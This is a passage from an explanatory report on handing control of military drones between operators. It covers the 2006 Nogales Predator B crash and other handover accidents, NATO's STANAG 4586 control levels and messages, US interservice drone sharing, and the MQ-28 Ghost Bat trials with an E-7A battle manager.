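He and the technician then resorted to the lost-link routine, which the technician triggered by switching off the ground transmitter. When the instructor arrived shortly afterwards, he saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. The crew tried to regain contact from the main ground station and a mobile one that had been running all night, but the aircraft had already descended below the line of sight of their antennas.

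### Why the lost-link routine failed

The routine was meant to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset course until somebody restored the link. Telemetry and radar data show that the aircraft began the routine, but it had no power to climb and the software could not reopen the fuel valve. The engine's automatic restart worked only with the condition lever forward, and the last command from the console was still to keep the valve closed.

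Once the engine had stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down equipment to save power, including its backup satellite link. This also disabled the backup automatic ignition, which needed the satellite system to be working. Even with enough electricity, the pilot could have used the satellite link only to adjust the autopilot's height, speed and heading.

The aircraft also turned off its transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. It then descended below the band reserved for it, between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, into airspace where other pilots would not expect it. Neither the pilot nor the air traffic controllers declared an emergency.

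The routine could handle the loss of a controller as long as the aircraft was working properly. At Nogales, the aircraft was descending because of a command from its controller, and switching off the transmitter removed the quickest way to correct that command.

### Blame and remedies

The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision by Customs and Border Protection as contributing factors. The NTSB (2007) issued 22 recommendations in October 2007, at the end of its first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident.

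Seventeen of the NTSB's recommendations went to Customs and Border Protection. The first was to have General Atomics change the system so that nobody could shut down an engine by accident. The NTSB also wanted distinct warnings, ranked by urgency, for a stopped engine or a frozen console, and a way to restart the engine after the aircraft had dropped out of radio range. It wanted the transponder and other essential equipment to keep working on battery power. It also recommended that Customs and Border Protection find out why the consoles froze, train pilots properly for emergencies, and have a backup pilot or someone equally capable within reach.

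The probable cause lists the pilot's error first, but the case against the console is at least as strong. In July 2004, 21 months before the crash, a crew was testing the Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, for the US Coast Guard when the left console failed. The crew switched to the right one, where a fuel control was out of position, and the engine stopped. That pilot used a checklist to restart it and recovered the aircraft. The 2006 crew made much the same mistake with similar equipment, which suggests that relying on pilots to be careful was not enough.

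### Matching the controls before the transfer

The checklist was there to ensure that the aircraft was handed over only if every setting on the receiving console matched the command the aircraft was already following, with a small tolerance for controls such as the throttle. At Nogales, the current command for the fuel valve was "open", but the receiving console was set to send "closed".

In the same month as the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), which proposed automating this check. The report described a "yoked interface", a procedure that makes every setting on the receiving station match the sending station before control passes between them. The settings could travel directly between the stations or through the aircraft's data link.

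If the old console has frozen, a new console that must read its settings from it may get outdated ones or none, and a strict check would then block the handover just when the pilot needs it. A rule requiring a pilot's consent has a similar problem if that pilot is dead. It would be safer to compare the new console with what the aircraft reports about itself, and to give the pilot a deliberate way to override the check if the aircraft can't report either.

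Handover checks should compare orders as well as lever positions. An MQ-9 crash on 24 November 2015 illustrates the difference. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a crew in New York State was flying a mission in the Middle East region when the aircraft's starter-generator failed. The aircraft had enough battery power to reach the nearest suitable base, and the crew arranged for a ground station there to land it. That station took control at 14,000 feet, and the propeller immediately went into reverse thrust. The aircraft slowed to 75 knots, stalled and fell 8,000 feet in less than a minute.

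The crew at the base asked the New York crew to "take it back", and they did, by satellite. By then all three units that move the control surfaces had failed, so the New York crew steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The loss cost $9.9 million. The receiving crew had not calibrated their station for the MQ-9, so its software misread the notches that mark the throttle's positions. With that fault, a pilot could match the other station's throttle setting and still send the wrong command. The U.S. Air Force had lost an MQ-9 in Nevada in December 2012 after a crew made a similar mistake, leaving the throttle settings wrong when they converted a console from the older MQ-1 Predator. That aircraft also went into reverse thrust and stalled, though no handover was involved.

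### How often handovers go wrong

Official reviews of military drone accidents contain several more cases. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed accident records from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Human factors, meaning crew errors or equipment that misled the crew, played a part in 8 of 12 serious Predator accidents. Six of the eight involved a mistake in procedure, and one of those six happened during a handover between ground stations. The crew did the checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived and crashed.

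Among the Army's smaller drones, human factors contributed to 15 of 32 accidents with the Hunter and 5 of 24 with the Shadow. At least one accident for each type involved a transfer of control. In the Shadow case, the automatic landing system failed, damaging one aircraft, and the crew sent it an order to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken, so it did not receive the order, and the ground station's software kept the order pending until it was acknowledged. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the software sent the pending order to that aircraft, which crashed.

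Controllers of drones that fly themselves have no throttle to match, but an order left over in a controller's software can still do harm, so the handover check needs to include any unsent or unanswered orders. Orders should also name the aircraft they are meant for.

Sometimes the dangerous setting is in the aircraft rather than on either set of controls. Williams describes a case in which a maintenance worker switched off a Hunter's autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. A pilot standing beside the runway took off by hand, which did not require the autopilot, and passed control to a pilot indoors who flew entirely through it. The second pilot did not notice the descent in time. Williams found handover mishaps in almost every unmanned system, and in most of these mishaps the receiving crew did not know how something was set.

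These reviews don't show how risky a handover is, because they count crashes but not the handovers that went well. Williams thought such accidents were infrequent. Most of the Hunter's human-factors accidents happened during takeoff or landing, as did most of those with the Navy's Pioneer drone.

The totals also depend on who classifies the accidents. FlightGlobal reports that an Air Force study attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical failure, and 12 of 15 major crashes between 2004 and 2006 to human factors. Williams, covering part of the earlier period, found human factors in two-thirds of the accidents. At least some of the difference between the two studies probably arises because Williams could put one accident in several categories.

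### Changes since the crash

After the Nogales crash, designers proposed to block a transfer between the two consoles whenever their levers were in different positions. When the NTSB wrote its letter in October 2007, Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the details that investigators needed to assess the proposal. Concannon, who worked for General Atomics, later wrote with Worrells in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that the company had changed both software and hardware to eliminate accidental shutdowns.

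In spring 2012 they surveyed 39 pilots and sensor operators who flew the company's drones for Customs and Border Protection or its contractors. Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had protection against accidental engine shutdown, and 32 that it could restart its engine without a link to the ground. Fewer thought the warnings were adequate (28 for visual warnings and 24 for audible ones). Twenty-six said their organisation required a backup pilot to be available. More than half disagreed that modern human-factors engineering had gone into the controls. The survey recorded only what crews believed, and nobody tested whether the protections worked.

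The condition lever could still stop an engine in flight in 2020. On 25 June, an Air Force crew launched a Reaper that they planned to hand to another crew above 18,000 feet. Stars and Stripes' *Gone in 65 seconds* reports that the pilot meant to push the flap lever forward but pulled the condition lever back instead, cutting off the fuel at about 150 feet. The aircraft hit the end of the runway 21 seconds later. Checking that the levers matched before the handover could not have prevented the crash, because the crew had not yet begun the handover.

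## Shared standards for passing control: STANAG 4586 and the US services' common control

The two consoles at Nogales came from the same manufacturer and stood side by side, but in a kill web the sending and receiving stations may come from different companies and belong to different countries. They need an agreed set of messages before one can pass a drone to the other. NATO's set is defined in its standardization agreement (STANAG) 4586. According to a draft of the third edition, the standard was needed because each country had bought drones with their own radio links and message formats, so one country's station could not command another's aircraft. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition, and some of the draft's message numbers and rules may have changed.

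### The station, the link and the translator

NATO's design has three main parts. The operator works at a core control station, which has screens and planning tools for many types of drone. The station can be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft, so a radar aircraft could carry one. A data link connects the station to the drone through a pair of matching radio terminals. The drone's manufacturer usually supplies the vehicle-specific module, which is software that translates the standard messages into the drone's own format and back.

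The module can run in the drone, on the ground or partly in each. Its location matters because the module grants and refuses control. If it runs in the drone, the drone keeps the only record of who has control. Two ground stations running separate copies of the module could have conflicting records.

Every type of drone also has equipment that a general standard can't cover, so the module can draw its own panels on the station's screen, much as a website appears in a browser. NATO gives the example of a fault in a drone's second engine. A warning light flashes on the standard display, the operator clicks on it, and the module sends a page of details about that engine. The Nogales pilot, who had no engine data on the screen in front of him, might have found the closed fuel valve sooner with such a page. But the station only displays the page, and an operator who is new to that type of drone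 may not understand it.

### Five levels of access

The standard has five "levels of interoperability", which describe how much access a station has to a drone.

| Level | What the station can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | A headquarters watches video that the drone's own station has passed on |
| 2 | Receive sensor data straight from the drone | A patrol picks up the video on a portable receiver |
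| 3 | Control or monitor the payload, such as a camera | A helicopter crew points the drone's camera |
| 4 | Control or monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | A battle manager sends the drone to a new patrol area |
| 5 | Control or monitor launch and recovery | A crew beside the runway lands the drone |

In the draft, the levels are independent, so a station with Level 4 can't point the camera unless it also has Level 3. But NATO's implementation guide describes Level 5 as including everything in Level 4, so two organisations that promise "Level 5" may mean different things.

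US Army helicopter crews have used Level 3 in service. In 2018, Birkey and colleagues described Apache crews who could point a Gray Eagle's sensors but not steer it, which means they had Level 3 but not Level 4. The U.S. Army (2026) bases its specifications for drones, including those that team with crewed aircraft, on STANAG 4586.

The levels match the four rights of control only loosely. Steering and tasking both belong to Level 4, so a fighter pilot who only wants to set a drone's task also gets the messages that change its heading, stop its engine or deliberately end its flight. Weapons count as payload, so they belong to Level 3. The draft has a standard message for commanding them, although another passage leaves weapons delivery to each manufacturer's own messages. No level corresponds to engagement authority, so a station may be able to send a release order even if its operator has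 no right to approve the shot.

Control of the camera and control of the aircraft can overlap. One of the standard flight modes, "Slave to Sensor", presumably makes the aircraft follow whatever its sensor is pointing at, so the person with Level 3 is in effect steering.

### A transfer, message by message

Suppose a ground crew is flying a drone and pointing its camera, and a battle manager in a radar aircraft is going to take over the flying. Most of the exchange uses two messages. Message #1, the "CUCS Authorisation Request", goes from a core control station to the vehicle-specific module. The module replies with Message #2, the "VSM Authorisation Response". Under NATO's rules, the transfer would go roughly like this:

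1. **Search.** The battle manager's station broadcasts Message #1 to find out which drones are available. If the module recognises the station as authorised, it sends back a separate Message #2 for each aircraft and payload it could offer.
2. **Release.** The ground station sends Message #1 in "Relinquish/Handoff" mode.
3. **Request.** The battle manager's station sends Message #1 again, asking for Level 4 on this particular drone. It specifies whether it wants to control the aircraft or only monitor it. The camera would need a separate request.
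4. **Grant or refusal.** The module answers with Message #2, which repeats what the station asked for and states what access it has granted.
5. **Confirmation.** Either side can ask for Message #17000, an acknowledgement that a message has arrived.

The first station has to release the drone before the second requests it, because the module must reject a second station's request while the first still has control. This leaves the drone without a controller between steps 2 and 4. Message #1 also has no field for naming the next controller, so another authorised station could claim the drone first. The draft lacks the safer rule that the old controller keeps control until the new one accepts, but the two crews can at least agree by voice on when to act.

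A drone with a single directional antenna needs an extra step because it can't point the antenna at both stations at once. NATO provides two messages for this step: Message #34000, "Vehicle Data Link Transition Coordination", and Message #35000, "Handover Status Report". A setting in Message #1 makes the module wait for Message #34000.

The acknowledgement in step 5 comes from software, so it doesn't show that the battle manager has noticed anything. The request in step 3 is slightly better evidence, because it comes from the receiving station. Other stations can also listen to the module's replies, so a nearby fighter's software could detect that the battle manager now controls the drone.

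After control has passed, every order still carries the ID numbers of its sender and recipient. The recipient's number might have prevented the Shadow crash in which a station sent one drone's engine-stop order to another, because the number would not have matched the second aircraft. The sender's number also lets the module reject late orders from a station that no longer has control.

It is less useful when a station loses control and later regains it, because a delayed order from the station's first period of control would then look valid. Numbering the orders would solve this, but the draft leaves the sequence-number field unused and fills it with −1. The time stamp is recommended but optional. If it is missing, the recipient has to assume that messages arrived in the order they were sent.

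### Override

A station flying a drone keeps control until it releases the drone, breaks the connection or loses control to another station's override. Under NATO's rules for Message #1, an override succeeds only if the current station is not asserting override itself, so an operator can lock out all other stations. The rules for Message #2 say the module must refuse a second station "unless that CUCS is commanding an override", but don't mention a lock. Two manufacturers could reasonably build modules that behave differently, and the difference might go unnoticed until two stations asserted override at once.

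If a fighter pilot locks the drone and is then shot down, a battle manager can't take control of it until the module registers the connection as broken. Neither message has an expiry time, unlike the timed grants described earlier, and NATO treats the response to a lost link as specific to each type of drone. If the drone isn't locked, any authorised station can take it from a pilot during an attack without giving a reason.

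The draft ranks the station flying the aircraft above one that controls only a payload, but it does not rank pilots, battle managers and ground crews against each other. Once the battle manager is flying the drone, they can also take control of the camera just by requesting it, even if the ground crew wants to keep it.

### What the new controller needs to know

STANAG 4586 does not cover operators' proficiency or the concept of operations, so the two crews need their own procedure for briefing whoever takes over. The new operator needs the briefing because much of what a drone will do next depends on earlier orders.

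For example, an operator can order a drone to hold an altitude only until its next waypoint, after which it returns to the altitude in its stored route. Suppose the stored altitude is 12,000 feet and the ground crew has sent the drone up to 20,000 feet on these terms. A battle manager who takes over shortly before the waypoint sees the drone flying level at 20,000 feet, and a minute later it descends. The module can report which altitude setting is in force, but the battle manager has to look for it.

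The draft also allows longer-term tasks with conditions. For instance, a station can tell the drone to do something after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The drone replies with the conditions it can meet and sends an update if these change during the flight. A new controller needs the list of pending tasks and the reasons for them, which the standard messages don't include.

A planner selects the drone's fallback behaviour before the flight, and the options differ in how much priority they give to the mission compared with the emergency. A battle manager who takes over the drone may assume that it will return home if it loses its link, when it is actually set to continue its mission.

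NATO lists some handover data as specific to the vehicle, which would have included the position of the fuel lever at Nogales. Under the standard, stopping an engine takes a separate message, #2008, so a station should not stop it merely by gaining control. But manual controls that need an immediate response can bypass the standard messages and connect directly to the module. NATO expects some older drones to work this way, and a lever connected like that could still cause the same accident.

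### What the US services have agreed and flown

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps plan to buy CCAs separately but want to be able to share them. In April 2023, Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, then the Navy's director of air warfare, said he was "very close" to a signed agreement under which the Navy and the Air Force could control each other's drones. TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* reports that by then the Navy had installed drone control stations on three aircraft carriers.

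That September, Brigadier General Dale White of the Air Force said that the Air Force and Navy had agreed to standardise the aircraft architecture, the communications links, the autonomy architecture and the ground-control segments, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 'fundamentals' of CCA drones*. An architecture here is a set of rules for how parts connect. A common autonomy architecture should make it easier to put one company's mission autonomy into another company's aircraft. The Navy's list was slightly different. Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that all three services had agreed on a baseline for command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems.

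The three services later worked under a memorandum of understanding covering the most important CCA subsystems. The Navy leads on the common control architecture and the ground station. It first needed its station, the MD-5, for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that will fly from carriers. The MD-5 runs Lockheed Martin software.

On 5 November 2024 the Navy used the MD-5 to command an aircraft in flight for the first time. NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy, General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station* reports that, after a test run, Navy pilots in Maryland controlled an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet standing in for a CCA, on a flight from the company's test site in California. The station sent flight commands through low-orbit satellites and received data from the aircraft's mission systems.

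This is good evidence that one company's station can command another company's drone from across the country, but much weaker evidence that services can share drones. General Atomics owned the aircraft and had organised the demonstration, so both ends had time to prepare. NAVAIR also describes no handover between two services' stations. A harder test would be for a Navy crew to take over an Air Force drone mid-flight at short notice.

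### One MQ-28, two air forces

Sharing between countries has reached a similar stage. Boeing Australia builds the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and in 2023 the US Navy, the US Air Force and the Royal Australian Air Force set up an arrangement to work on it together. In June 2026 a Boeing official said that US and Australian fighter pilots would have the technical ability to take turns flying the same MQ-28, according to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*

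The MQ-28 did not win the first US CCA competition, but it has flown in US-led exercises (Novelly, 2026, *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise*). In one of them, it flew with a US F-15EX fighter (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). This is weaker evidence of shared control than the flights in which Australian battle managers commanded MQ-28s from an E-7 Wedgetail, because flying beside a fighter does not show that the fighter's pilot was commanding the MQ-28.

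The official spoke only of "technical ability". Before an American pilot takes over an Australian MQ-28, the two governments would need to agree on what orders the pilot may give and whose rules apply to weapons. Under STANAG 4586, the owner could program the vehicle-specific module to let a foreign station point the sensors but not fly the aircraft. The standard's levels are too coarse for a rule such as "patrol here, but don't cross that border", which would need extra software or a pilot who follows instructions.

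### Would the drones be interchangeable?

The Navy and Air Force will buy different drones, but Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, a later director of air warfare for the Navy, made the stronger claim in April 2025 that common standards would make them "interchangeable" as well as interoperable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Eyes 'Interchangeable' CCAs with Air Force, Lessons from MQ-25*.

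TWZ imagined a mission in which an Air Force B-21 bomber takes control of drones launched from a Navy carrier, takes them into defended airspace, and returns them to Navy control on the way out. If the services used a standard like STANAG 4586, the bomber would need a radio terminal that matched the drones' and the right encryption keys, loaded before takeoff or sent securely in flight. Unless the drones handled the standard messages themselves, someone would also have to install the drones' vehicle-specific module in the bomber's control station and test it there.

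The bomber's crew might still be unable to use the drones' sensor data. NATO explains that two systems can both qualify for Level 2 while using different data formats. Countries can also adopt the standard "in whole or in part", so two countries that have adopted it may have implemented different parts.

The crew would also need training. A Navy drone and an Air Force drone may respond differently to the same order to patrol because they run different software. NATO acknowledges that operators need minimum standards of proficiency but leaves them out of STANAG 4586. It also expects safety regulators to certify combinations of one system's station with another's aircraft, although they can do this in advance.

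Landing would be the hardest part to share. The draft's only standard messages specific to Level 5 are a few basic flight modes, such as "Launch" and "Autoland Engage", because launch and recovery depend heavily on the aircraft. This doesn't matter much in TWZ's example, since a Navy crew takes back control of the drones before they return to the carrier. But if the carrier's station failed, the bomber's crew probably could not land the drones on the ship.

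The US Army's experience suggests that agreeing on a standard still leaves much work to do. To make its own drones work together, the Army maintains detailed specifications on top of STANAG 4586, including "private" messages for functions the standard doesn't cover. The group that maintains them has more than 650 members from over 100 organisations. The latest set has a "more robust handover process", which lets one platform interact with several others at once. US export controls restrict access to the specifications, so a foreign manufacturer might not be able to obtain them.

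Donnelly's claim is therefore plausible for the middle of a flight, between services that have prepared together, but much less plausible for a whole mission or for a crew that first encounters the other service's drone in the air.

### Keeping out a false controller

The more stations that can take control of a drone, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. In STANAG 4586, each station has an ID number made up of a country code (27 for the US), a code for the type of equipment and a serial number. Anyone who knows a station's number can copy it, so the number doesn't prove who sent a message. Messages can also include a checksum, a total calculated from their contents, which reveals accidental damage but doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger could calculate the correct total.

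Neither Message #1 nor Message #2 has a field for a password or digital signature, so protection has to come from the data link. NATO refers users who need encryption to separate work on the subject. If the link is encrypted, someone without the key can't send a valid request for control.

However, encryption alone may not show which station sent a message. If every station uses the same key, an enemy who captures one working station can pretend to be any of the others and use override to take their drones. Giving each station its own key and requiring a signature on every request would limit the damage, because the drones could then reject requests from the captured station and still accept them from the rest. But a drone can only check signatures from stations it can recognise, and in an emergency the only battle manager within range may be one that nobody included before takeoff.

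An operator at any station with Level 4 control can also send message #2009, which orders a drone to erase its encryption keys, for example when it is about to be captured. Ending a drone's flight takes two messages, one to arm the system and one to carry out the order, but erasing its keys takes only one. Afterwards the drone can't read encrypted orders from anyone, so if the message were sent by mistake, the drone's own crew could not restore the link from the ground.

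## From the ground to an airborne battle manager: the MQ-28 Ghost Bat trials

The Royal Australian Air Force has flown Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat combat drones with a controller aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft, and one of the drones has fired a missile with that controller's approval. The Ghost Bat is a jet about 12 metres long that can reach 40,000 feet and has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles. These flights are the best public evidence that a battle manager can do the job Birkey and colleagues had in mind in 2018, but most of the evidence comes from Boeing and the Australian government, which both want to sell the aircraft abroad.

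### One operator and three drones

Boeing (2025) announced the first trial on 16 June 2025. One operator aboard an airborne E-7A took control of two flying MQ-28s and a simulated third, and directed them against an airborne target. The drones practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. Boeing's Australian subsidiary wrote the software with the Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

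Boeing did not say who launched the drones, but ground crews normally do. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), two people in a ground control station operate an MQ-28, one for launch and recovery and the other for the mission. A crewed aircraft can also control it. Glen Ferguson, Boeing's MQ-28 programme director, describes the sequence in AuManufacturing's *First RAAF pilot trains on Ghost Bat UAS*. The launch and recovery operator oversees the takeoff, then hands the drone to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F, who give it a task. The ground operator takes it back for the landing. A Reaper sortie traditionally has the same two handovers.

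The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) places the trial at Woomera, a test range in South Australia. Neither the government nor Boeing has published the orders the operator could give, the radio link that carried them, or the steps for passing control. It is also unclear how far apart the aircraft were and whether the operator had other work to do. Ferguson called the trial a "critical first step" towards building partners' software and communications "natively" into the E-7A, which suggests that the operator was using equipment added for the trial.

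Accounts of the target differ. The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) calls it simulated. The headline of Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* implies that the drones destroyed it, but neither Boeing nor the government claimed that. The trial shows that one person can direct three drones through a planned mission. Workload experiments are needed to establish how busy that person was and whether they could have coped with a fault in one of the drones.

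In September, Boeing (2025) reported that the year's demonstrations had covered the first four steps of the kill chain, from finding a target to choosing a weapon for it. The E-7A was the only crewed aircraft it listed, although in June it had also promised flights with F/A-18F and F-35 fighters. A fighter took part in the next step, the attack.

### Who approved the missile shot

On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 shot down a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone, over Woomera. It used an AIM-120, the Australian air force's standard medium-range air-to-air missile. An E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took part. Boeing (2025) published an outline of the mission the next day, and Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, described it to reporters in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025). Boeing gave more detail two months later, which appears in TWZ's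 *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales*. Together they give this sequence:

| Stage | What happened | Who controlled the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The three aircraft took off from separate places | Probably a ground operator |
| Handover | An E-7A operator took "custodianship" of the airborne drone | E-7A operator |
| Patrol | The drone flew a defensive orbit, teamed with the Super Hornet | E-7A operator |
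| Detection | The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data | E-7A operator |
| Interception | The drone left its orbit and moved into position | E-7A operator |
| Attack | The E-7A operator authorised the shot, and the drone fired | E-7A operator |
| Return | The drone flew back to Woomera | Not disclosed, but probably a ground operator for the landing |

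According to Boeing, the drone needed only four major commands: take off, fly the patrol orbit, leave the orbit to intercept the target, and arm and release the missile once within firing parameters. The E-7A operator took over after takeoff, so someone else must have given the first command.

Boeing and Chappell both say the approval came from the E-7A. Chappell said the custodian there gave the drone the authority "to deploy, engage and fire". This was less than the complete "custody" that Jobe described in 2022, because the drone's onboard software steered it and the Super Hornet supplied the identification on which the approval depended.

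Neither account mentions whether a more senior officer had to clear the shot first. Such clearance hardly matters when the target is a drone on a test range, but in a war, an E-7A operator would need either authority delegated before takeoff or a working link to someone with that authority.

The fourth command also let the software decide exactly when to release the missile. A human was still in the loop, because a person had approved an attack on this particular target. But an operator may want to withdraw approval before the launch, for example after learning that the target is friendly, and that requires a working link. Boeing hasn't disclosed how much time passed between the approval and the shot, or whether losing the link would have cancelled the approval.

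The test reversed the pilot-first order of the 2018 proposal. The battle manager controlled the drone while a fighter crew flew with it and tracked the same target. In the published accounts, the fighter crew never took control, and nobody cut the E-7A's link to test whether the crew could take over. The test is therefore good evidence for one planned handover, early in the flight and before any fighting, but it doesn't show whether an unplanned handover would work.

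The team also prepared the shot carefully, taking nine months from idea to firing according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), or under eight according to Boeing. The government announced the result together with about A$1.4 billion of new funding (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). Boeing's claim to a world first applies only to the AIM-120, because a Turkish drone, the Kizilelma, had already destroyed a target drone with a Turkish missile (TWZ, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*).

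### The Ghost Bat in 2026

The MQ-28 then went abroad, making three flights from Point Mugu, a US Navy base in California, according to Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026). In June it flew from the island of Rota, in the Northern Marianas, during the US-led exercise Valiant Shield. The crewed aircraft that flew with it included two types of radar aircraft, the E-3 and the US Navy's E-2D, according to Novelly. American battle managers may therefore have been in the air with the drone, but no published account describes any of them controlling it. D'Urso could not establish whether the crew of the F-15EX that flew with it controlled it.

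The only control point the US Air Force has described was on the ground. In Tran's *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, whose airmen supported the drone on Rota, says the ground control unit needed electric power and fuel to generate it, and the operators needed communications to plan. A radar aircraft is an obvious target, but a ground station on a small island is also vulnerable because it depends on fuel and communications and can't move away from an attack.

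On 1 December 2026, *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reported a test at Point Mugu. The drone flew itself to a release point while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. After a Boeing operator at a ground station authorised the attack, the drone released a small guided bomb and landed itself. Boeing has not disclosed the date of the test or the type of target, and its video shows technicians loading an inert bomb.

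Within about a year, MQ-28s had released weapons with the approval of an operator in a radar aircraft and of a company employee on the ground. Either kind of station can therefore hold engagement authority over the same type of drone, but these releases don't show that the authority can move from one to the other during a flight, as a kill web would require. Australia has ordered 18 MQ-28s, eight of them test aircraft, and plans to bring the first operational version into service in 2028.

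### Three tests with other controllers

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa had put a battle manager in a much smaller aircraft in 2024. The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024) describes how the battle manager, in an L-39 light jet trainer, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets. AI software flew the L-29s through their autopilots, and the two jets worked together against two mock enemy aircraft, using virtual sensors and weapons. This was the third test in the series and the first in which a human oversaw the AI in real time.

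The battle manager in the L-39 gave much the same kind of order as the one in the E-7A, naming a target and leaving the flying to software. Giving such orders evidently doesn't require a large aircraft full of consoles. But the scenario had only two opponents, so the test offers little evidence about how well a battle manager in a small jet could keep track of a large battle. The Aviationist's account describes no handover.

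The US Marines have tested a handover from the ground to an aircraft with a far simpler drone. In May 2026 they launched a Neros Archer, a small attack drone, from the ground in southern California and passed control to operators in a UH-1Y helicopter orbiting miles away (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*). An Archer's operator steers it by hand while watching live video from the drone. This handover is harder than the MQ-28's in that the new operator has to start steering at once, while an MQ-28 can carry on with its last task, but easier in that there are no pending orders to inherit. The Marines mainly wanted to know whether they could release such a drone from a moving helicopter and then steer it from the back of the aircraft.

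Only Airbus has described both a handover and a return of control. Its uncrewed version of the UH-72 helicopter is meant to carry supplies for the Marines. According to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026), in September 2026 a team with a portable tablet, more than 20 kilometres from the main crew in Grand Prairie, Texas, took control of the helicopter. The team ordered a series of autonomous manoeuvres and then gave control back to the main ground station. An MQ-28 flight is supposed to include the same return of control before landing, but the Australian accounts end with the missile shot. However, the Airbus test used a cargo aircraft and no opponent, and both teams were on the ground and cooperating. Like the Marines, Airbus reported no attempt to take control from a team that had stopped answering.

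### Is a radar aircraft a good place for the controller?

The Strategist's *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat* argues for sending armed drones ahead while crewed fighters and radar aircraft direct them from the rear. If the drones could only scout, crewed aircraft would still have to go forward to shoot.

Battle managers have a wide view, and an E-7A has room for several of them. If one operator gets too busy, a colleague at another console can take over a drone, and the two can confirm the change aloud, as pilots sharing a cockpit do. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* adds that the crew could use the drones as extra sensors to spot and track targets.

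Transmitting also adds less risk for an E-7A than for a stealth fighter. An enemy can already detect an E-7A by its radar emissions, so sending a short message every second to keep control of a drone makes the E-7A only slightly easier to detect. The drone's replies could still reveal the drone.

The E-7A's altitude gives it a longer radio range than a ground station. The maximum range of a line-of-sight link is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An E-7A at 9,000 metres could reach a drone at 300 metres from about 460 kilometres away, while a ground antenna 10 metres high could reach the same drone from only about 84 kilometres. Hills, weak transmitters and jamming reduce these distances.

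The main objection is that the E-7A, a converted airliner, is easy to see on radar. Australia wants MQ-28s to protect it, yet in the December test the MQ-28 needed the E-7A's approval to fire. If an enemy jams the link between them, the escorts can't begin a new attack, just when the E-7A is most likely to need them. If the enemy shoots down the E-7A first, every drone it controls needs a new controller at the same moment.

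Staying far from the fight is safer for the E-7A, but its operators then depend on others for a close view. In December the Super Hornet identified the target, so the arrangement needed one link from the fighter to the E-7A and another from the E-7A to the drone. If each link works 90% of the time and fails independently, both work at once only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the Super Hornet's crew could also approve the shot over their own link to the drone, at least one of the two routes would work about 98% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because jamming near the target could cut both routes at once. However, the fighter's link to a drone beside it is short and therefore harder to jam.

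In June 2026, Boeing (2026) announced beyond-the-horizon links that let the MQ-28's custodian work from an aircraft, a ground station or a ship at any distance. An E-7A could then stay well out of danger. But the links also weaken the case for putting the custodian in an aircraft, because a battle manager on the ground could receive the E-7A's radar picture over a network and command the drone from there. The E-7A would still have the advantage of a direct radio link if the long-distance links failed.

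The stronger arrangement is probably the one Australia flew in December, with the battle manager aboard the E-7A controlling the drone, plus an agreement before takeoff that the fighter crew flying beside the drone can take over if the E-7A loses contact. The F/A-18F Super Hornet suits this better than most fighters because it has a second seat, so one person could fly while the other controls the drone.

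## Fighter pilot or command centre: the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

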